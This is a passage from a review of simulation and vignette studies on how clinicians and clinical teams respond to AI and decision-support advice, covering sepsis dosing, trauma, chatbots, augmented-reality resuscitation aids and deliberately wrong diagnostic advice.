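The two Imperial experiments cannot show how much the move from paper to mannequin changed doctors' behaviour. The average shift in fluid was similar (90 ml an hour in the written cases and 80 ml after safe advice in the mock ward), but this means little because the first figure compares different doctors and the second compares each doctor's answers before and after the advice. The patients and the advice also differed. A direct test would give the six mock-ward patients, with the same recommendations, to a second group of doctors on paper. The mock ward clearly added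 behaviour that the written cases had left out, such as calling for a senior doctor, giving way to a nurse, or ignoring an explanation on the wall.

### No published test in live care

Nobody appears to have published a live test of a sepsis dosing tool of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues, writing in May 2026, call the lack of prospective randomised trials of "AI clinicians" a major barrier to their use. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) finds the same problem across medicine, where many programs score well on old records but there is little evidence from care. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) presents another method for recommending fluid and vasopressor doses, again tested only on stored records. Testing is a little further along for other conditions, and Festor and colleagues cite a small 2023 trial of reinforcement learning to control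 blood sugar in type 2 diabetes.

The Imperial team did plan to use the program in patient care. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a first study at two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", in which the program runs on current patients' data but the doctors on duty do not see its advice. The researchers could compare its recommendations with what the doctors did. Off-duty doctors reviewed the recommendations for safety, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registration of the next study.

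In XP2, the program was to run in real time beside actual patients in four London intensive care units. It was a feasibility study with a target of 64 participants, meant mainly to find out how often the system would fail, freeze or lack the data it needed. The researchers also planned to ask doctors whether they would change their prescription because of the AI, and whether they would intervene if its dose were about to be given automatically. That is almost word for word the question from the mock ward, so the answers would have allowed an unusually direct comparison between simulation and live use.

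Those answers have not appeared. MedPath lists the study as not yet recruiting. Another copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, now lists the study's status as "unknown", with a planned completion date of June 2023 and a last update in February 2023.

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a protocol from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a simpler test to run before live use. Clinicians read treatment plans, some written by an AI and some by humans, and judge how safe and appropriate each one is and whether an AI or a human wrote it. The researchers expected results in 2026. The study can show whether an AI's plans look reasonable to experts, but not what a doctor on a night shift would do with a plan that looks slightly wrong.

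## Emergency teams using decision support in simulated crises

The sepsis experiments tested one doctor at a time, but teams usually handle emergencies. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team treats an injured child at Children's National Hospital in Washington. A surgeon and an emergency physician lead together, a junior surgeon examines the child and reports the findings, and nurses measure vital signs and set up drips. If the hospital adds a decision-support tool, somebody has to enter the findings, and somebody has to read the output and pass it on to the others. Both tasks take attention away from the child. A test in which one doctor works on a preloaded case does not include these tasks.

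Team members can also disagree about the output. In the sepsis study by Festor and colleagues, a nurse following a script argued for the AI's dose. The study therefore measured whether a doctor would give way, not how colleagues who have noticed different things settle an argument.

### Disagreement in real teams

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, filmed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses in Switzerland as they treated a mannequin in 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose one of three emergencies, such as septic shock or a collapsed lung after an accident. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adjusts itself to the patient's breathing. All the participants had worked with it for at least six months, which is unusual because participants in such studies often first see the tool minutes before the test. Staff had to open the ventilator's screens and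 look for patterns in the data, because it did not suggest diagnoses.

An observer coded 9,850 events from the films, including each time someone asked a colleague for information, looked for it on the ventilator, proposed a new explanation for the patient's condition or voiced a doubt about what a colleague was saying or doing. Two intensive care specialists scored the treatment, and the researchers split the teams into a better and a worse half. They calculated whether one kind of event directly followed another more often than expected by chance.

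In the better teams, people voiced doubts directly after looking at the ventilator far more often than chance would predict (z = 5.09, where anything above 1.96 is statistically significant). In the weaker teams, the difference from chance was not significant (z = 0.87). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they consulted the ventilator. In one example, a participant rejected a colleague's theory that fluid was pressing on the heart, pointing out that the ventilator showed very shallow breaths and that the right lung sounded wrong. After asking a colleague for information, people in both groups voiced doubts slightly less often than chance would predict. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when the evidence comes from a machine.

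The data fit that explanation but do not establish it. Skilled teams may both read ventilators better and argue more. Also, a question to a colleague is normally followed by an answer, so a doubt is less likely to come next. The researchers tested each half of the teams against chance but did not compare the two halves directly. Dividing the difference between the two z-scores by √2 gives a rough comparison. The result is about 3.0 for doubts, which chance would rarely produce, but only about 1.0 for new explanations, which the researchers also reported as more closely linked to the ventilator in better teams. Even this comparison overstates the evidence, because it treats thousands of remarks from 45 teams as independent.

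The ventilator's data were also a reliable basis for an argument. A team whose members quote a wrong recommendation at each other might do worse than a team with no AI, but the study did not test this because it included no deliberate errors.

### Advice that arrives after the decision

In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians worked alone and online rather than in a simulated team, but the experiment does show how early trauma team leaders decide on treatment. The 35 participants came from six US hospital systems, with 20 in surgery, 10 in emergency medicine and 5 in critical care. Each went through 12 cases adapted from the records of real injured children. A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, much as a team leader would hear them at the bedside. The recordings lasted about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30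 seconds after the end to choose the urgent treatments the child needed. The analysis covered two of these, blood transfusion and neurosurgery.

Participants had no AI in three cases. In another three, a display summarised the findings as the voice gave them, marking abnormal results and using colour to show changes in vital signs. In the remaining six, the display also showed a risk level and a recommendation for each treatment after the recording ended. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made 3 of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

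With the summary and recommendations, participants made the right decision about 65% of the time, compared with about 56% without AI. After adjustment for differences such as specialty, the odds of a right decision were 1.80 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone brought no clear improvement (odds ratio 1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the summary alone and the summary with recommendations was not statistically significant either, so these results do not establish that adding recommendations works better. Neither kind of support made participants faster or slower.

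In about half of all decisions, participants chose a first answer before hearing any of the hospital's examination findings, and they later changed only 11% of their first answers. In a third of the decisions with recommendations (134 of 408), they had already moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

Those who did see the advice rarely acted on it. When a correct recommendation appeared, participants had already chosen the wrong answer in 66 decisions, and they corrected only 15 of them. When a wrong recommendation appeared, they had already chosen the right answer in 31 decisions, and they abandoned it in 2. Under-reliance was therefore a much bigger problem than over-reliance in this experiment, at least among people who had answered before seeing the advice. Participants waited for a wrong recommendation before answering in only 12 decisions, and they got 6 of those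 right.

The recommendations probably do not account for the whole improvement. Until the recording ended, participants saw the same kind of display whether or not a recommendation was coming. Yet the answers they settled on during the recording were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was coming and 55% of the time when none was. The 64% is slightly too high because it excludes 16 decisions in which participants corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation. Chance or differences between the cases probably produced part of the gap.

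Twelve participants said afterwards that they had ignored the recommendations, while 18 said they had considered them. Some of the 12 thought the advice lacked nuance. Others did not trust it because it could be wrong and they knew nothing about how the system had learned. One senior surgeon knew how colleagues had trained, and so trusted them, but had no such grounds for trusting the AI. This was reasonable, because the researchers had deliberately told participants nothing about how the system was developed. A hospital introducing a real tool would presumably tell its staff more, and fewer of them might ignore it.

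The cases also make the benefit look larger than it would be on an ordinary shift, because the researchers picked children whose need for blood or surgery was borderline, where advice matters most. For neurosurgery, the "right" answer was whatever the child's own surgeons had done.

The problem of delayed information did not arise in the simulations, because the display updated by itself. The researchers assumed that a finished system would pick up vital signs and examination findings automatically. In a trauma room, many findings are only spoken aloud until someone writes them down, so the AI would receive them at the same time as the team or later. Waiting for more information would make its advice more accurate, but the leaders might have decided by then. Mastrianni and colleagues regard this trade-off as one of the two main barriers to using such recommendations in emergencies, along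 with how divided clinicians are about them. Some participants worried that going against the AI would cause distrust within the team or legal trouble later.

### Student teams with a chatbot on a laptop

Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, randomised eight existing teams of final-year medical students in Finland (41 students). Four teams had a laptop with the free version of ChatGPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which they could use however they liked, while the other four had no chatbot. Every team answered questions while working through 18 trauma tasks, which included clearing an airway and inserting a chest tube in a cardboard model.

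The chatbot did not help. Across the 18 tasks, teams with it gave 60 right answers out of 72 (83%), compared with 67 out of 72 (93%) for teams without it. Average response times were about the same. The session leader rated each team's collaboration from 1 to 5, giving every team without the chatbot a 5 and the teams with it 3, 3, 4 and 5.

Neither the difference in accuracy (p = 0.06) nor in teamwork (p = 0.08) was statistically significant. With four teams in each group, the usual rank test cannot give a p-value below about 0.03 even if every team in one group outscores every team in the other, so only a very consistent effect could have reached significance. More teams would not fix the teamwork ratings, because the session leader could see which teams had a laptop and used an unvalidated scale. The researchers also registered the study on the last day of data collection and had not named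 a main outcome in advance.

The session leaders' notes may be more useful than the scores. Students with the chatbot often turned to the laptop or read its answers in silence when they would otherwise have talked the case through. Reading replaced discussion, which probably explains why these teams were no slower. They also tended to leave decisions to the chatbot without checking its answers among themselves.

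The pattern of mistakes is consistent with this. All four chatbot teams failed the same three tasks: describing how surgeons fix a broken shinbone with a metal rod, ranking the complications of that operation, and saying when a patient with a chest drain needs open chest surgery. Of the four teams without the chatbot, three got the first task right, two the second, and all four the third. The chatbot teams did better on one task, listing what each compartment of the lower leg contains, which all four got right compared with two of the others. Teams that copy from the same model will tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, whereas separate groups of students make different mistakes. But the researchers did not save the questions or answers, so nobody can check whether the chatbot caused the three shared failures.

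All the teams chose to type in Finnish, and the researchers noticed several factual errors in ChatGPT-4o mini's replies. They think the language contributed to the errors, though no team used English for comparison. The model was weak even in early 2025, when the sessions took place, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But better answers would not necessarily get the students talking again, because a team would have more reason to read them in silence.

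### Typing and checking during a diabetic emergency

Experienced doctors had a different complaint about a chatbot in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026). The simulated patient was a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Doctors treat it over many hours with fluid, insulin and potassium, adjusting the amounts as new blood results arrive. The work involves a lot of arithmetic and a detailed guideline, both of which a computer ought to handle well.

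Twelve Italian specialists in childhood diabetes each led a team through the same case and could consult a chatbot throughout. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the researchers had given it the current guidelines and a way to do calculations. Afterwards the specialists rated it on the User Experience Questionnaire, a standard form with a scale from −3 to +3. They gave it +1.4 for novelty but −1.05 for clarity, −1.1 for dependability and −1.2 for efficiency.

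In interviews after the session, team members said the chatbot created extra work. They had to collect and enter exact, timed measurements, then filter and check its long answers just when they were busiest. Monzani and colleagues point out that a team able to gather all this data correctly during an emergency probably already knows how to treat the child. They add that a chatbot cannot determine whether a strange potassium result is real or comes from a damaged blood sample.

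These complaints are believable, but the study's design doesn't support the larger conclusions the paper draws from them. According to its subtitle, the simulation showed that AI is not ready to lead the treatment of ketoacidosis, yet a specialist led every session. The researchers also conclude that the chatbot increased the doctors' mental workload, but no team treated the same child without it, and the only evidence on workload comes from observation and interviews. They set out to assess performance as well as opinions, but they report no treatment errors, delays or doses. The teams could have treated the child better with the chatbot than without it, even if they disliked it.

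All 12 participants had worked on the Italian guidelines for this condition, so they had less to gain from a chatbot that repeats guidelines than almost any other doctors. The researchers chose experts to make the test demanding. A hospital would more likely want the tool for a junior doctor working at night who sees one such child a year, and that doctor might be willing to do some typing to get a correct insulin rate.

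GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are much more capable, so they should give shorter and more accurate answers. But someone will still have to enter the blood results unless the hospital connects the chatbot to the laboratory and the monitors.

### Giving the data entry to one nurse

A trial of a different tool used the same questionnaire and got the opposite result. Siebert, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest*, tested InterFACE-AR, which users rated between +1.7 and +2.3 on every scale. The system follows the American Heart Association's published steps for treating a child whose heart has stopped, and the researchers do not describe any AI in it. The trial is still relevant to AI tools because they would face the same problem of getting information in and out of a crowded room.

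The nurse who keeps the record taps each event into a tablet. Software uses these entries to work out the next step and shows it on a 65-inch wall screen. The team leader and the nurse who prepares the drugs also wear augmented-reality headsets, which place text and images over their view of the room. The leader sees timers and the next tasks, while the drugs nurse sees which doses to prepare. The leader does not have to enter anything, and the nurse with the tablet would otherwise write the same events on paper. This arrangement may explain much of the gap between the two sets of ratings, although the users and the emergencies also differed.

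The researchers randomised 18 teams at simulation centres in Geneva and Calgary to use the system or the Association's pocket card. Each team had three clinicians and three actors. The actors did the chest compressions, managed the airway and operated the defibrillator. In the 12-minute scenario, a child's heart stopped because of too much potassium in the blood.

Teams with the system gave the first dose of adrenaline after 97 seconds on average, compared with 114 seconds for teams with the card. The 95% confidence interval runs from 51 seconds faster to 17 seconds slower, so it is unclear whether the system speeds up the first dose. It did help with the timing of later doses, which the guideline spaces three to five minutes apart. With the system, 2 of 19 intervals fell outside that range, compared with 9 of 21 with the card. People easily lose track of four minutes during a resuscitation,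 and the software used a four-minute timer, though a simple alarm clock might have done nearly as well. *Effectiveness of a Novel Tablet Application in Reducing Guideline Deviations* (2023) reports a similar benefit from a cheaper tool, a step-by-step tablet app. In that randomised simulation trial, teams with the app departed from the guideline less often than teams with a pocket card or no aid.

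The trial also exposed a design flaw in InterFACE-AR. Teams are supposed to check the heart rhythm every two minutes and give an electric shock if needed. Experienced teams charge the defibrillator 15 to 20 seconds early so it is ready on time. The system did not prompt teams to do this, so shocks tended to come 15 to 20 seconds late. Some teams with the card also gave the shock sooner because they stopped compressions early when they noticed a change of rhythm. The system did not allow a check before two minutes. Shocks deviated from the scheduled time by an average of 47 seconds with the system and 26 seconds with the card, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

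Siebert and colleagues suspect another cause. The timer may have started when the nurse recorded that compressions had restarted, rather than when they actually restarted. If so, every late tap on the tablet would delay the next shock. This problem could not have appeared in a test with one doctor and a complete case on the screen.

### Whose workload fell

*Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork* (Cheng, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper on the same 18 sessions, compared workload by role. Participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about burdens such as effort, time pressure and frustration that gives a total score from 0 to 100. The changes below are for teams with the system relative to teams with the card.

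| Role | Change in workload | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | −15.0 | −27.0 to −4.6 |
| Nurse keeping the record | −13.7 | −26.7 to −0.4 |
| Nurse preparing drugs | −12.8 | −26.4 to 1.0 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the system relieved the leader and the record-keeping nurse but not the drugs nurse. The table does not support such a sharp division, because all three reductions are about the same size and the one for the drugs nurse only just misses statistical significance, with nine people in each group. The researchers attribute the difference to the drugs nurse having to press virtual buttons in the headset. They may be right, but the difference is small. Leaders reported more physical effort with the system, perhaps because they had to turn their heads to find four separate images around the room.

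Teamwork scores were higher with the system, at 39.2 out of 54 compared with 35.8, while leadership scores were almost identical. This looks like the reverse of the Finnish result, where teams with a chatbot tended to score lower. One possible reason is that everyone could see the wall screen, whereas the students had to gather around a laptop or wait for someone to read from it. The trial cannot separate the effect of the screen from that of the headsets, but a larger trial is meant to do so. It will randomise 400 participants to the headsets, the screen, both or neither, and should finish in 2028, according to the trial-listing site Syfrah (2024).

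The teamwork result also has weaknesses. The raters could see the headsets in the videos they watched. Four of the nine leaders with the system were resuscitation instructors, compared with one of the nine with the card. The two papers' accounts of the preparation also differ. Siebert and colleagues report that both groups walked through a practice scenario, but Cheng and colleagues report that only the teams with the system did, while the others spent the time reading the card and discussing their approach. If Cheng and colleagues are correct, the rehearsal may explain some of the better teamwork.

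Researchers will also need other measures for tools that use AI. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that existing teamwork scales, including the one in this trial, cover only how people work with each other. A team could communicate perfectly while agreeing to follow bad advice. They want new scales that also record whether team members asked the AI for what they needed and whether they were right to overrule it. They also want the simulated AI to respond as slowly as the real product and fail in the same ways.

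### Moving the test into the real department

The research team set up and calibrated the equipment before each session with the headsets. Staff responding to a child's cardiac arrest on a ward would not have time to do this. Cheng and colleagues therefore want future studies to examine how long setup takes in a real clinical environment.

In situ simulation suits such questions because it uses the real room and equipment. Observers look for latent safety threats, which are faults that go unnoticed until an emergency. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* describes 74 sessions over two years, in places ranging from the labour ward to the hospital lobby. The sessions revealed 106 distinct threats. For example, staff did not know where the defibrillator was, or opened a kit and found a needle of the wrong size. Many of the threats were organisational, such as having no clear leader.

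Decision-support software can fail in equally mundane ways. A login may have expired, or a screen may be badly placed. A tool may also be missing a data feed. For example, if results from the emergency department's blood-gas machine never reach it, it may calculate a dose from yesterday's potassium level.

An in situ test will find a missing data feed only if the researchers plan for it. A mannequin has no medical record, so they have to create a test patient in the hospital's system and send the blood results by the normal route. If they type in the results by hand to keep the session moving, they bypass the connection they should be testing.

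There is some evidence that these sessions can disrupt care for real patients. *IN SITU* (2026) compared 13 announced and 5 unannounced simulations in the emergency department of a major trauma centre. More patients left without seeing a doctor after the unannounced ones, and staff preferred to have a warning. Five sessions are too few to be sure of the effect, but a hospital might still choose to announce its tests. The drawback for decision support is that staff who know a test is coming will probably remember to open the new tool, and whether they would remember without a warning is one of the main things a hospital needs to find out.

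Finding a safety threat is also useful only if someone fixes it. According to *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* (2025), some hospitals' programmes have fixed most of the threats they found, while others have fixed few.

Published in situ tests of AI decision support are hard to find. The closest recent example, a trial with US ambulance crews, tested an app without AI. According to Syfrah (2025), the researchers aimed to recruit 222 participants and randomised crews to the app or to their usual aids for two simulated emergencies involving children. A crew enters only the child's age and the type of emergency, such as cardiac arrest or childbirth. The app then reads out the next steps at set times, with drug doses and equipment sizes for a child of that age. The researchers mainly measure how quickly crews complete the recommended steps. The trial finished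 in June 2026, but its results do not appear to have been published.

The app's design avoids several of the problems seen in the simulation centres. It needs almost no typing, and everyone in the ambulance can hear it. It needs so little information because it follows a fixed sequence, so two crews who enter the same age and emergency get the same instructions. A chatbot's answer depends on what people ask and how they phrase it. To test one in situ, researchers would have to record every question and reply along with the treatment. Otherwise they could not tell whether a mistake began with the chatbot, the person typing or a colleague who misheard the answer.

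## Wrong diagnostic advice in written cases

A diagnosis is easier to grade than a dose for treating sepsis, because specialists can study the patient's full record afterwards and agree on an answer. Researchers can therefore give clinicians a wrong diagnosis on purpose and count how many extra mistakes the clinicians make. Earlier researchers had tried this with computer prompts on mammograms, but two experiments published in 2021 and 2023 became the usual starting point for testing diagnostic advice from modern AI.

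### Accurate and biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the larger of the two in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have several of these at once, and each needs a different treatment.

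The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each went through nine vignettes and judged whether each of the three conditions was present. The vignettes gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The first two came without AI, to measure unaided accuracy. The next six came with a model's rating for each condition, and the last came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague.

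Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Real models can learn similar shortcuts. For example, Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study, that a model trained on records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women could learn that being female lowers the risk.

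The researchers also randomised participants to see the ratings alone (231 people) or with an explanation (226 people). The explanation was a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model's rating. Unaided clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table applies the changes reported by The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, to that figure.

| | Ratings alone | Ratings with heatmap |
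|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

In 1,000 assessments, unaided clinicians would make about 270 mistakes. The accurate model's ratings would prevent 29 of them, while the biased model's would add 113. As with the medical students' chest X-rays, there is a break-even point. Without heatmaps, a tool reaches it when it behaves like the biased model in 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of assessments. With heatmaps, the figure is 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%. A tool that is biased for more than a fifth of its patients could therefore do more harm than good, even if it is accurate for the rest.

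As before, the calculation counts every mistake equally. But with the biased ratings alone, most of the extra mistakes were false alarms, in which clinicians diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. An unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does less harm than untreated pneumonia. However, the 11.3 points may understate the effect of wrong advice, because a biased model is sometimes right by accident, as when a patient over 80 does have pneumonia.

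### Why the heatmaps did not help

Clinicians who saw the heatmaps did not do significantly better with biased advice than those who saw only the ratings. The researchers had expected the heatmaps to help clinicians recognise the biased models, because the coloured areas had nothing to do with the disease. For the model that relied on age, for example, the heatmap highlighted low bone density.

Malcom and Smith report Jabbour's explanation that a clinician has to understand both what heatmaps are and what the particular heatmap implies. The participants were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. A heatmap also shows only where the model found something, not what it found, so a clinician could easily take colour over the chest as a sign of pneumonia.

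Even a clinician who spots the flaw learns only that the rating is worthless, and must still make the diagnosis after seeing the one it suggested. Many clinicians may not study the heatmap at all. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that doctors in the mock-ward sepsis experiment did not look noticeably longer at the explanations when the advice was dangerous. The paper also cites an earlier study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations.

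In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) criticizes such explanations more generally, pointing out that software computes them after the prediction, as an approximation of what the model did. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and a persuasive one may raise trust without helping the doctor tell good advice from bad. These flaws probably weren't the main problem in the Michigan experiment, where clinicians followed the ratings even though the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant areas.

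An explanation in words might be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), while neither of the other formats significantly improved accuracy.

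Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when GPT-4 gave its reasoning, compared with 63% to 80% of the time when the first diagnosis on the list was wrong. But they also followed only 25% to 31% of wrong diagnoses given without an explanation, so the reasoning made them no better at rejecting errors than no explanation. It seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it produced the reasoning (80% of cases compared with 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant.

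### The same bad advice from a human

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors treat bad advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short case history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. The researchers described both as performing about as well as experts in the field.

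The advice was wrong in two of each participant's eight cases. Radiologists were right about 90% of the time when the advice was correct and 50% when it was wrong. For the other doctors, the figures were about 75% and 38%. The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often.

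The 40-point gap for radiologists combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the two effects can't be separated. When the advice was wrong, the researchers counted any disagreement with it as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong. Doctors' real accuracy with wrong advice may therefore have been below 50% and 38%.

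Gaube and colleagues also argue that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice. They found that 28% of radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses they were given, while another 28% rejected both. But if every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each one, 25% would have accepted both and 25% would have rejected both. The results for the other doctors are also close to what chance would produce. Two wrong diagnoses per doctor are too few to show which doctors are consistently susceptible.

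The type of case made a clearer difference. Wrong advice misled doctors most when the abnormality was in a known blind spot, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A doctor who misses the abnormality has no reason to doubt advice that doesn't mention it. The researchers had deliberately included these cases.

A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that non-specialist physicians benefited from correct AI advice that came with an explanation.

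### Errors the model made by itself

The biased models of 2023 were artificial, so the Michigan team next used a model's genuine mistakes. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect the same three causes of respiratory failure and ran it on the records of 45 real patients. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to settle the diagnoses. The researchers then asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat nine of these patients each, the first three without AI.

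For the conditions that the model mostly got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment in 62% of unaided cases and 50% of cases where they saw the model's predictions. This 12-point fall is close to the 11.3-point fall with the biased models, which suggests that those models were not unusually misleading. The comparison is rough because the first study measured diagnoses and the second measured treatments.

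The 2025 study was mainly designed to test a possible remedy, hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong. In place of these predictions, a second group of clinicians saw a message that the model left the decision to them. Before starting, they had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. They chose the right treatment 55% of the time. Unnecessary treatment fell back to its unaided level, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions that still had a rating.

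Developers often use stored data to estimate the benefit of hiding doubtful predictions, assuming that doctors who get no prediction will decide as they would have without the tool. This experiment shows that the assumption can be wrong. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which no real system could do, so a real version would probably do worse.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

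In all these experiments, clinicians never learned what happened to the patient. At work they often do, and they might stop trusting a tool if its advice does not match what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through the online survey platform Prolific.

The physicians imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time, knowing only how an AI had labeled each one. The AI labeled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness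 in each group from 0 to 100.

The correct rating was the difference between two recovery rates:

effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive": share treated, average rating | 89%, 69.5 | 78%, 67.6 |
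| "Low sensitivity": share treated, average rating | 56%, 51.0 | 37%, 47.2 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the patients with the "low sensitivity" label. In the second, they gave a useless drug to more than half of all patients and came to believe it worked.

The labels helped produce the evidence that seemed to confirm them. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, although the whole difference came from the physician's decisions about whom to treat. To see the mistake, physicians had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, and then the untreated patients. Only about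 three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated, which left little to compare.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the classification outweighed the evidence. This is too strong a claim about the difference between the groups. A doctor who has treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and seen 70% of each group recover, cannot rule out a true difference in recovery rates of up to about 28 points. The physicians' ratings differed by 18.5 points, so someone who trusted the AI to begin with could reasonably still believe in a difference of that size.

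The evidence against the drug was much stronger in the second experiment. The average physician treated about 34 patients and left 26 untreated, and both groups recovered equally often. This would rule out a benefit of more than about 23 points, yet physicians rated the drug at 47 and 68 for the two types of patient. In both experiments, the average rating for the "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. That would not explain the lower rating for the other patients, who recovered just as often when treated, so the label must have had some effect too.

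It is less clear that the AI was responsible. The same team had earlier found similar results in members of the public, using labels it did not attribute to an AI. Neither new experiment included a group with labels from a human expert or a group with no labels. The second result in particular may mostly reflect people's general tendency to credit a treatment when most patients get better.

Vinas and colleagues also discuss the objection that deferring to the AI could have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians had no knowledge of the disease to check the AI's label against. The instructions did not say whether anyone had tested the AI, so many participants probably assumed that someone had. The researchers reply that this might justify the treatment decisions, but that physicians should have based their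 final ratings on the recoveries they had seen. The reply is convincing for the useless drug but less convincing for the difference between the groups.

What people know about the AI seems to affect how much of its bias they take on. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a similar task in which 175 university students classified invented tissue samples. According to its title, a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias people took on. It is uncertain whether practising doctors would respond in the same way.

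### What seeded errors measure

The only ethical way to test how clinicians respond to deliberately wrong advice is to use invented or old cases. But the researchers choose how many errors to include, how large the errors are and how believable they look, and these choices affect the result.

The design affects the share of wrong advice at which a tool stops being useful. In the table, this share is the gain from good advice divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from wrong advice. The last row comes from *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in which participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and heatmap.

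| Experiment | Gain with good advice | Loss with bad advice | Break-even share of bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan 2023, ratings alone | 2.9 points | 11.3 points | 20% |
| Michigan 2023, with heatmaps | 4.4 points | 9.1 points | 33% |
| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | 21 points | 11 points | 66% |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 74% |

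Participants, tasks and errors differed across the rows, so no single row shows how well people in general withstand bad advice. In the X-ray experiment, students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, twice the average loss for all participants.

Sánchez objects that 12 of the 40 suggestions in a mammography experiment were wrong, far more than in practice, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it does not estimate how large the effect is in routine screening. The same limitation applies to later experiments in which other researchers planted errors in chatbots' answers.

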